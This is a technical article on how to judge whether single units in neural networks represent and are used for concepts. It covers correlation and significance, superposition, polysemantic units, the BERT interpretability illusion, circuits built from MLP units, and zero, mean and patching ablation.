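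The lowest possible p-value for saliency is 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction, so saliency can never be significant on its own. The result therefore depends on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. But a unit can have high selectivity with only a weak relation to the diagnosis if it ranks low for all the other diagnoses. This means the table doesn't show how much any unit reveals about a patient. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because units in a network influence one another and diagnoses tend to occur together.

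*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) describes a tool the team released in April 2026 that fixes much of this. Saliency is now the normalised mutual information, from 0 to 1, so it measures strength instead of rank. Selectivity is still a unit's saliency for one diagnosis as a share of its total saliency across diagnoses. Shuffling replaces the theoretical null distributions. Each shuffle moves all of a patient visit's diagnoses together, which preserves the links between them, and the correction for multiple tests uses the highest score from each shuffle. The team also dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases.

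In a newer TabPFN with 4,608 units, fewer than 1% (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective. The best pairs involved heart failure, depression, obesity and cancer, among others. Congenital conditions and transport accidents no longer appeared, although the search still included all 24 broad groups of diagnoses, and the two significant results from January did not recur. The reason is unclear because the network, the data and the scores had all changed. Neither study reports a comparison with an untrained TabPFN, so some of the units that passed might also exist without training.

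### Significance and strength

With a million inputs, the correlation between an unrelated unit and the target has a standard deviation of 0.001. A correlation of 0.01 is then ten standard deviations from 0, and it stays significant after correcting for 10,000 tested units. Yet it explains only 0.01% of the variance in the target. If both variables follow bell curves, guessing that the target is above its median when the activation is above its own is right 50.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

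With few inputs, by contrast, a useful unit can fail the correction for the number of units tested. In a search of 10,000 units on 200 inputs, about four unrelated units will have correlations above 0.25 or below -0.25 by chance, so a unit with 0.25 fails any reasonable correction. Its true correlation may still be 0.25, which would make it far more useful than the unit with 0.01. Recording 1,000 new inputs for this one unit would settle whether the correlation is real, because 0.25 would then be about eight standard deviations from 0.

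## Why one unit can mislead about a distributed representation

A unit's correlation with a target, even when measured accurately, can mislead about how the network represents that target. The next layer takes input from many units at once, so a quantity that a hundred units determine jointly may correlate weakly or not at all with each one. A unit can also correlate strongly with a target while encoding other quantities too. How often this happens depends on whether the network's features align with individual units, which varies between networks and between parts of the same network.

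### A sum, a product and a rotation

Suppose a network's prediction is the sum of 100 independent units, each with standard deviation σ. Because the units are independent, each unit's covariance with the sum is its own variance, σ², and the standard deviation of the sum is 10σ. The correlation between a unit and the prediction is therefore σ² / (σ × 10σ) = 0.1. Each unit explains only 1% of the prediction's variance, but the 100 units together determine the prediction exactly. The sum of any 25 units has a correlation of 0.5 with the prediction, and the sum of any 81 has a correlation of 0.9.

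In a search of 10,000 units on 1,000 inputs, the largest correlation that arises by chance is about 0.14. Only about ten of the 100 units would happen to have a correlation above that, so the search would miss the rest.

Correlations between units cause the opposite problem, because a unit can then score high without contributing to the sum. If every pair of the 100 units has a correlation of 0.25, each unit's correlation with the sum rises to 0.51. An extra unit that has the same correlation of 0.25 with each of the 100, but isn't part of the sum, would score 0.49, so the score barely distinguishes it from the units that contribute.

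A product can hide the relation completely. Take two independent units, G and H, that are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a prediction that is G × H:

| Unit G | Unit H | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The prediction is +1 half the time for every value of G, and for every value of H. Each unit alone therefore has a Spearman correlation of 0 with the prediction, a mutual information of 0 and, with unlimited inputs, a MIC of 0. The two units together determine the prediction, but a linear probe that reads both also fails, because its best weights are zero.

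The next layer can compute the product with two ReLU units, max(0, G + H) and max(0, −G − H), whose sum minus 1 equals G × H. Each of these has a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction, so a search of single units would succeed in that layer. Testing pairs instead takes far more computation, since a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs. It would also miss a product of three such units, because any two of them carry no information about the product.

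The correlations are exactly zero only when the inputs are balanced. H's correlation with the prediction is 0.2 if G is +1 on 60% of inputs and −0.2 if G is +1 on 40%. An analyst might report that H encodes the prediction, when the result mostly reflects the choice of test set.

In the third case, a network stores two independent features of equal variance, x and y, such as the brightness of an image and the size of an object. It stores them in two units, u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, which amounts to rotating them by 45 degrees. Each unit has a correlation of about 0.71 in absolute value with each feature. An analyst who tested only for brightness would mistake u for a good but noisy brightness unit, when the apparent noise is the object's size. The network has lost no information, because x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2.

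A rotation by an angle θ gives correlations of cos θ and sin θ. With 256 features in 256 units, a random rotation spreads each feature across the units, so its typical correlation with any one of them is 1/√256, or about 0.06.

### When a unit is a natural axis

Nothing discourages such rotations in a layer that only multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and passes the result to another matrix, W₂. If a rotation O is applied to the layer's output, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ cancels it, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single unit in such a layer could therefore represent any feature while the network computed the same function.

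ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. It turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, using the formulas for u and v, we get (0, 1.41). ReLU leaves this pair unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotated network computes something different, which can lead training to favor some directions over others.

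*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *privileged basis* for directions that the architecture makes special in this way. The units of convolutional layers have a privileged basis, as do the hidden units in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Word embeddings don't, and neither does the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) presents a test of whether activations cluster around the special directions after training, and reports that the choice of activation function determines which directions are special.

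Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single units match human concepts in AlexNet, an image network they trained to recognise types of places. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of its activations. They compared these with regions that people had labelled as concepts such as "lamp". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two sets of regions covered.

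They then rotated the 256 activations at random and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A later layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated activations contained the same information. The 4% threshold is lenient, but it was the same before and after the rotation, so the drop is good evidence that training had aligned many features with single units in this layer.

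### More features than units

A network may also need to represent more features than it has units. It then stores the features as overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in a layer of n units, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as cos 72° = 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and as −0.81 on the other two features. A ReLU at the output removes the negative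 values, and a small negative bias reduces the positive ones. The scheme works because rare features seldom occur together.

A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition makes some polysemantic units unavoidable, since there are too few units for every feature to have its own. But a layer can also have polysemantic units without superposition, as when the 45-degree rotation produced two of them with only two features.

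In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer a ReLU, five units and ten features of unequal importance. The solution with the lowest error depended on how often the features were active:

| Chance that a feature is active | Lowest-error solution |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, with one unit each |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with one unit each, and three more in the other two units |
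| 5% to 8% | Eight features in five polysemantic units |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each with its own pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so in the last solution each unit helps represent four features. If those features vary equally, the unit has a correlation of about 0.5 with each. Someone who knows only that this unit is active will guess the feature correctly about a quarter of the time, but also knowing which other unit is active identifies the feature.

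Each of these solutions was the best of 1,000 training runs, and the ReLU only restricted the network. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks on a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. Again, each unit encoded one feature when features were active 30% of the time, but the units were highly polysemantic when features were active 0.1% of the time.

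In between, many units had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller weights. Such a unit's highest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its lower activations come from a mixture of features. The unit for dogs and snow in ResNet-50 shows a similar split between high and low activations.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) estimates how many things a polysemantic unit in a real image network responds to. It groups the image patches that activate each unit most strongly. Most of the units it could split had two or three groups. Features that appear only at lower activations would add to that number.

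In language models, a unit may seem polysemantic when it is not. One that responds to both river banks and savings banks might be responding only to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing sentence pairs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. It argues that measures of superposition do not distinguish the effect of a shared word from that of unrelated meanings sharing units.

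### Three meanings for unit 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how a unit can seem to encode one simple concept when it doesn't. BERT converts a sentence into vectors of 768 numbers. They took the final-layer vector for a marker at the start of each sentence and treated each of the 768 numbers as a unit. They then looked at the sentences with the highest activations in several collections of text. For unit 221, these had clear but unrelated themes:

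| Collection | Sentences | Sentences that activated unit 221 most |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Events, each beginning with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

To find out how common this was, they added 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia. Annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 groups (80%) of top-activating sentences for single units and in 4 of 29 groups (14%) of random sentences. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

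They also tested random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all 768 units. Both annotators found patterns in 27 of these 33 groups (82%), so the units were no easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures. In AlexNet, by contrast, random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves did. One likely reason is that BERT's final vector does not come straight from a function like ReLU, so its units are less distinct from other directions. The tests also differed, because the annotators could name any pattern they noticed, whereas AlexNet's units had to match labelled regions.

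Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so the top sentences from two collections come from different regions of BERT's space. They may also activate the unit to different degrees, since the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between collections.

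The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten most extreme sentences in any direction may be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among each group's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances were more alike in groups where annotators had found a pattern, which supports this explanation. Finally, the annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per group and another found 1.6.

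Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the full range of activations, sorting the sentences into five equal-count bins by a unit's activation and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each bin. Within a single collection, the counts rose or fell steadily across the bins for 23% to 30% of unit-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. Chance would produce that about once in 13 million pairs, so some units do have a consistent relation with certain words. But over 90% of the steady trends in any one collection did not hold in all four.

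### Concepts in different ranges of one unit

A unit that responds to several concepts may still distinguish them by activating at a different level for each. Haider and colleagues proposed this after finding that news articles on four topics produced separate clusters of activations in some of Llama's units. In GPT-2, the clusters overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

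They also looked at articles from different parts of the cluster for Llama unit 1525, which was mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the centre were about processors and chips. Those at the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription prices for wireless internet, and those at the lower end mixed it with sport or world affairs. These few examples fit separate ranges, but the unit's activation could also vary with a single graded property, such as how commercial an article is.

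Correlation could miss a topic that has its own range of activations. Suppose three equally common topics produce activations around 1, 2 and 3, with the same scatter and no overlap. The middle topic's average activation is 2, the same as the average over all articles, so the correlation between the unit and a label for this topic is 0. But an activation close to 2 identifies the topic perfectly. MIC would be 0.92, the entropy of a label that applies to a third of the inputs.

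Haider and colleagues define a concept's range as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. This range includes nearly all of the concept's activations, but often many others too. If the activations for two topics follow bell curves with equal spread and averages two standard deviations apart, 69% of the second topic's activations fall within the first topic's range.

Their intervention on Llama suggests that the real overlap is large. They set 30% of a layer's units to zero, but only when an activation was within the range for one news topic. Accuracy fell by 94 percentage points on that topic and by 48 on the others. When they set the same units to zero regardless of activation, accuracy fell by 93 and 66 points, respectively. The ranges therefore separate the topics somewhat, but far from cleanly.

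Haider and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2, more than 60% of the units with the highest activations for one class of film review were among the highest for the other class. They take this as evidence of polysemantic units. It is weak evidence, because units with large activations on every input would rank among the highest for both classes.

### Single units against groups

Comparing single units with groups on the same task is the most direct way to find out whether a representation is distributed. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) did this in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, using 522 short sentences such as "He smiles" and "Who smiles?". For every pair of sentences, they measured the distance between BERT's activations, both in single units and across all 768 units of a layer. They then fitted models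 that predict these distances from the grammatical features on which the sentences differ, such as tense.

The group version generally explained more of the variance in every layer. From layer 4 on, the typical unit fitted worse, but a growing number of exceptional units fitted almost as well as the whole layer. Layer 5 had four clusters of units, each responding mainly to one feature: question or statement, type of subject, whether the subject is animate, or tense. In layers 6 to 12, only the cluster for questions and statements remained, alongside a mixed group.

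Jalouzot and colleagues also added units one at a time, starting with the best. In every layer, the fit was best with 10 to 100 units. The best group could not do worse than the single unit the search started from, so the useful result is the group's size, which is much larger than one but far smaller than the layer.

These units come from the same kind of vector that produced the illusion in BERT, so units can be selective even without a ReLU to make them special. But 522 sentences built from a few templates are an even narrower sample than questions from Quora, and a unit that follows tense in them might follow something else in ordinary text.

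Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, worked in the other direction, predicting properties of words from activations. They trained a linear classifier on all 9,984 units of BERT and ranked the units by their weights. To check the ranking, they kept 20% of the units and set the rest to zero. They also found the smallest group of top units that could match the full set within half a percentage point after retraining the classifier:

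| Task | All units | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% | 400 |
| Type of meaning | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 400 |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% | 1,000 |
| Role in sentence structure | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% | 1,500 |

For parts of speech, the ranking clearly separates useful units from others. For sentence structure, random units do almost as well as the top ones, which suggests that many units carry similar information. The low scores for random units may understate how much information they carry, because the classifier kept the weights it had learned with all the units present. A classifier trained on the random units alone might do much better.

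Large groups of units have an advantage unrelated to the network, because they give the classifier more inputs to memorise with. Durrani and colleagues tested for this by assigning each word an arbitrary label. With all 9,984 units, the classifier still got about 82% of these labels right, compared with 64% for the best 400 units. A group's lead over a single unit is therefore convincing only if the lead is smaller in a control like this.

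Ranking units by their classifier weights can also mislead. If two units are exact copies, a classifier may put all the weight on one or split it between them, even though their correlations with the target are identical. A low weight may mean only that another unit carries the same information.

### Circuits made of single units

Because of superposition, many researchers have switched from studying units to studying features from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations h as Dz, where D contains many more directions than the layer has units, and only a few entries of z are non-zero for any input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work that broke natural images into a few basic patterns and found that they resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

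*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that single units can do as well as these features if researchers choose the right units. An MLP block expands its input into a wide layer of units, applies a function to each, and then compresses the result. Arora and colleagues used the activations before compression, which have a privileged basis, while earlier comparisons had used the compressed output, which does not.

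Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to estimate how much each unit affected the choice between the singular and plural verb. They kept the units with the largest effects and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. If the kept units form a good circuit, the model should still choose the right verb, and averaging the circuit's units instead should stop it from doing so.

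On 40 new pairs per sentence type, circuits of MLP units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the compressed outputs. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results, similar to circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Circuits of MLP units were again about 100 times smaller than those made from the compressed outputs in Gemma 2 2B, and were also much smaller in the larger Gemma 2 9B. In both models, they remained competitive with circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

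A second task used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 units had large effects. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Scaling just one unit from the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

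These results are strong evidence that single units are sensible axes inside MLP blocks and that a small share of the units can control a simple behaviour, but they don't show that one unit is usually enough. If 200 independent units contributed equally to a prediction, each would have a correlation of only 0.07 with it. The team also chose units by their effect on the output, so the units with the highest correlations might be different.

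Each unit in a small circuit may still have several meanings. Arora and colleagues studied what the units do in one task at a time, and a unit that helps choose "are" may do something unrelated in a recipe. Replacing the other units with their averages also preserves whatever is common to all the test sentences, so the 200 units account only for the choice between singular and plural. The knowledge that a verb should come next can be in other units. In the Texas circuit, 234 of the 257 units are outside the six groups.

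In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide further support for studying single units. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP block using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Across 13 transcoders, a substantial share of the active features in late layers, often over half, were close copies of single MLP units. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were such copies. The copies were much rarer in early layers, so the case for studying single units is weaker there.

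They also found that a unit's highest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but activations from its whole range were noticeably harder to interpret. This agrees with the pattern of primary and secondary features in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. A correlation uses the whole range, so the secondary features affect it even when the top examples are easy to interpret.

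Single units did badly at detecting specific pairs of adjacent words. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best detected it. The text that activated this unit most almost never contained the pair, whereas for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. Yet the chosen units had an average P of 0.988, where P is the probability that an example with the pair activates the unit more than an example without it. Both results can occur together when pairs are rare. If a pair occurs once in 10,000 positions, a P of 0.988 means that, on average, about 120 other positions activate the unit more than the pair does.

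The results for colour were similar, on a smaller scale. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic units active in layer 22 and none that responded only to red. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four units. When one of these features was active, the activations of a contributing unit formed a cluster separate from its responses to unrelated things.

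## Testing whether the network uses the unit

To find out whether a network uses a unit, an analyst has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes. Correlation can't replace this test, even in the last hidden layer, where every unit connects directly to the output. But the test's result depends on the value that replaces the activation, and removing an important unit sometimes has no visible effect.

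### High correlation, zero weight

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …. Unit J has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0, so the output equals J's activation. Unit K's activation has a correlation of 0.9 with J's, and therefore with the output. But changing K's activation to any other value doesn't affect the output, because K's weight is 0.

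The covariance between any unit j and the output shows where such a correlation comes from:

Cov(aⱼ, y) = wⱼ Var(aⱼ) + Σ wᵢ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ), summing over all other units i

Only the first term depends on the unit's own connection to the output. The sum comes from other units with related activations, and for K it accounts for the whole covariance.

A unit's correlation with the output can also have the opposite sign from its weight. Suppose J and K both have a variance of 1, and K's weight changes from 0 to −0.2. K's covariance with the output is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and its correlation is 0.85. The output tends to be higher when K's activation is higher, even though K's negative weight lowers the output.

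Correlation can also miss a unit that the network uses. If the output is y = 2J + K, where the activations J and K each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, then K's covariance with the output is −1 + 1 = 0. But holding K at its average would typically change the output by about 1, which is large compared with the output's standard deviation of 1.73.

In this simple network, the analyst could read the weights to tell whether the output depends on the unit. Outgoing weights aren't enough for a unit in an earlier layer, because it affects the output through many later units, whose responses also depend on the rest of the input.

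### What to put in the unit's place

The analyst runs the network twice on each input, replacing the unit's activation the second time, and averages the change in the output over many inputs. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average over a reference set of inputs, and activation patching replaces it with the unit's activation on one other input.

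In the last layer of the simple network, replacing a unit's activation a with a value v changes the output by w(v − a), where w is the unit's weight. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 and its activation varies between 9 and 11, with a mean of 10. When the activation is 11, zero ablation changes the output by −22 and mean ablation changes it by −2. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A unit that always outputs 10 carries no information about the input, but zero ablation could make it look essential.

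Zero ablation therefore assumes that 0 is a neutral value. That is plausible for a ReLU unit that usually outputs 0, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no general reason to expect it. The choice between the two methods matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both to ablate the units most selective for various grammatical rules, then compared the drops in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, the drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

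Mean ablation relies on the average being a normal value for the unit. If a unit's activations form two separate clusters, the average may never occur on a real input, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would. Replacing the activation with the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input avoids this problem because the unit really takes that value, though it may still be unusual for the input being tested.

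Activation patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible. The analyst records the unit's activation on the first input, x, and inserts it while the network processes the second, x′. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write the effect as

Δ = f(x′; a ← a(x)) − f(x′)

where f is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two words. If Δ is large, the unit's activation is enough to move the output towards what the network gives for x. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the original output needs that activation. The answers can differ, since other units may be able to produce the original output without it. If the two inputs also differ in length or topic, the patch carries those differences too.

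Any of these interventions also needs a comparison with random units. In the study of grammatical rules, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but ablating random units the same way lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar.

Trying several replacements for a unit's activation is a further safeguard. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both zero and mean ablation can push activations outside their normal distribution. It repeated its main test on Qwen2.5-32B with zero, mean and patched activations. In all three cases, ablating the units for one domain of tasks hurt performance in that domain more than in the others.

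### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the units that best encode a grammatical property are also the ones a model uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT with 768 units per layer, and properties such as tense, number and gender. They ranked the units in three ways:

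- by their weights in a linear classifier, the method of Dalvi and colleagues;
- by adding the most informative unit at each step, assuming that activations follow bell curves;
- by the difference in average activation between, say, past-tense and present-tense verbs.

When the groups of units were small, a classifier could best predict the property from those chosen by the bell-curve ranking. But when Antverg and Belinkov altered the chosen units and observed the model's output, this ranking generally did worst, and ranking by the difference in averages usually did best.

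Zero ablation was nearly useless for this comparison. In most set-ups, zeroing about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase the model's errors. The input had no masked words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had been given, and the remaining units probably held enough information for that. With 600 to 700 units zeroed, the model mostly output meaningless punctuation.

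They had more success shifting the activations. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they added to each chosen unit a multiple of the difference between its past-tense and present-tense averages. A successful shift would change "makes" into "made", not "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units changed 49% of the words, and in 37% of cases the output was the same word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 units changed only 1% of the words and never just the gender. Zeroing removes evidence that a word is feminine, whereas shifting also supplies evidence that it is masculine.

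The shifts show that later layers respond to these units, but they are weaker evidence about normal processing. The shift for the highest-ranked unit was eight times the difference between its averages, which may put the unit far outside its usual range. The comparison also favours the third ranking, because each shift is proportional to the difference that method uses to rank the units, and this accounts for part of its lead over the bell-curve ranking.

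Changing many units together can also work when changing one does not. In the 17-model audit of number units, clamping one selective unit did not steer the model, but changing activations along a direction across the whole population did.

### Ranking the same units both ways

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026), Kadir, Hossain and colleagues ranked units in five language models by a binned score and by ablation. Each prompt gave a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The team first looked for heads whose removal hurt this task more than other tasks, and kept between one and nine per model. They treated each dimension of a head's output as a unit.

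For the binned ranking, they sorted a unit's activations into eight equal-count bins and computed the mutual information, which they call information gain, between the bin and the type of prompt (an arithmetic problem or a request for a network address). For the ablation ranking, they set the unit to zero at every position in the prompt and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell.

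They also trained simple classifiers to recognise the retrieval prompts, either from the top unit in the ablation ranking or from all the selected heads. The scores below give P, here the probability that a classifier scores a random retrieval prompt above a random other prompt. The new data paired internet records from a different source with trivia questions:

| Model | Top units in the two rankings | One unit | Whole heads | One unit, new data | Whole heads, new data |
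|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same unit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different units | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different units | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different units | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

The two rankings agreed on the top unit in only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues suggest this is because several units carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Ties could also explain it. If several units separate retrieval prompts from arithmetic perfectly, they all have the maximum information gain and their order is arbitrary. The rankings also have different targets, the type of prompt for one and the answer for the other.

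A unit can matter to the output and still be a poor detector. In Qwen3-8B, the unit with the largest ablation effect scored 0.665, close to the average of 0.633 for random units from the same head. In the other four models, the top unit scored at least 0.969, well above the random units.

Most of those high scores fell when the data changed. In three models, the single-unit classifier did worse than guessing, so the unit's relation to the label had reversed. The whole heads did much better, but they were still imperfect detectors of network information. When the prompt contained no record, the whole-head classifier in both Gemma models flagged every question that asked for an IP address, evidently because of the wording.

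### A unit for the word "an"

Some single units have a clear effect on the output. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the token " an" after a text about climbing an apple tree and picking its fruit, and " a" if the tree is a lemon tree. Researchers patched activations from the apple text into the model's run on the lemon text, one unit at a time. Unit 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Patching the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other units roughly cancelled out.

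The effect occurs because the unit's outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as the vector the model uses to score " an". A high activation therefore raises that score directly.

The researchers then ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and plotted how often " an" was its top prediction at each level of the unit's activation. The share rose with activation until " an" was always the top prediction. The rise was noisy because other units also promote " an", so the model can predict it when this unit's activation is low, and because a competing word's score can rise at the same time as this unit's activation. A similar unit for " though" had a much messier plot because it also promotes " however", and each prediction of " however" was counted as a miss.

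Spearman correlation and MIC would almost certainly have missed the " an" unit, because both give low scores to units that detect rare targets, and the model predicted " an" on only about 0.015% of the tokens. The binned plot showed the relationship because it grouped tokens by activation, which put the few relevant ones together.

### Units specialised for a label

Xin, Lin and Yu (*What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, 2019) looked for specialised units in LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory units that carry information from word to word. They scored how sensitive each memory unit is to each label, then dropped units from the network. Accuracy on a label fell significantly when they dropped units specialised for it, while dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy.

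An analyst who measures only overall accuracy can easily miss a unit that matters for only one label. If a label applies to 1% of inputs, and removing a unit makes the network get all of those inputs wrong but no others, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites a similar result for the image network AlexNet. Removing the ten units most informative about a class lowered detection of that class by more than 40% on average.

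### Units that change confidence

A unit can also change the output without changing the prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied units in the last MLP block that have large outgoing weights but hardly favour any token over another. They found such units in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

These units work through the normalisation step just before the output, which divides the model's final vector by its standard deviation. The units add to the vector in directions that the output weights map to almost zero. This makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the rest of it, including the parts that determine the token scores.

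For example, suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving all the scores gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each unit twice, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random units in GPT-2 Small, but it made a large difference for six confidence units and removed most of the effect for some of them.

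One of the six, unit 2378, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. When a text repeats itself, the model predicts the next token with very high confidence. Preventing the unit's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repetition reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism differently, by retraining GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, mean ablation of the three strongest confidence units had no effect on the loss. Retraining with normalisation left in place also weakened the units' effect, so retraining probably explains part of the change, but the effect disappeared completely only without normalisation.

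Ablating these units looks harmless if the analyst checks only whether the predicted token changes, but not if the analyst measures entropy or loss. The outgoing weights are also misleading, because they make the units appear to do almost nothing.

### Units that only look unnecessary

Suppose two units are both 1 on images of cats and 0 on other images, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output for a cat at 1, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both changes the output to 0.

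To deal with such redundancy, Amjad and colleagues removed units in growing numbers rather than one at a time. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, then scored each unit by the mutual information between its activation and the true class. They sorted activations into two bins, which for ReLU units separate zero from positive values. Then they set units to zero in order of score.

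Within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing low-scoring units generally did less damage than removing random ones, and removing high-scoring units did more. This is good evidence that a correlational score can give some indication of how much a network uses a unit, although the relation was weaker in networks with sigmoid activation functions or batch normalisation.

Across layers, the relation was weak or reversed. In networks that classified digits, removing the lowest-scoring units from the whole network did more damage than removing random ones. Most of these units were in the first layer, where each carries little information about the class, but the second layer computes its informative units from them. The second layer also had many units that could replace one another. An analyst who ranks all of a network's units in one list will therefore tend to pick late, replaceable units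 over essential early ones.

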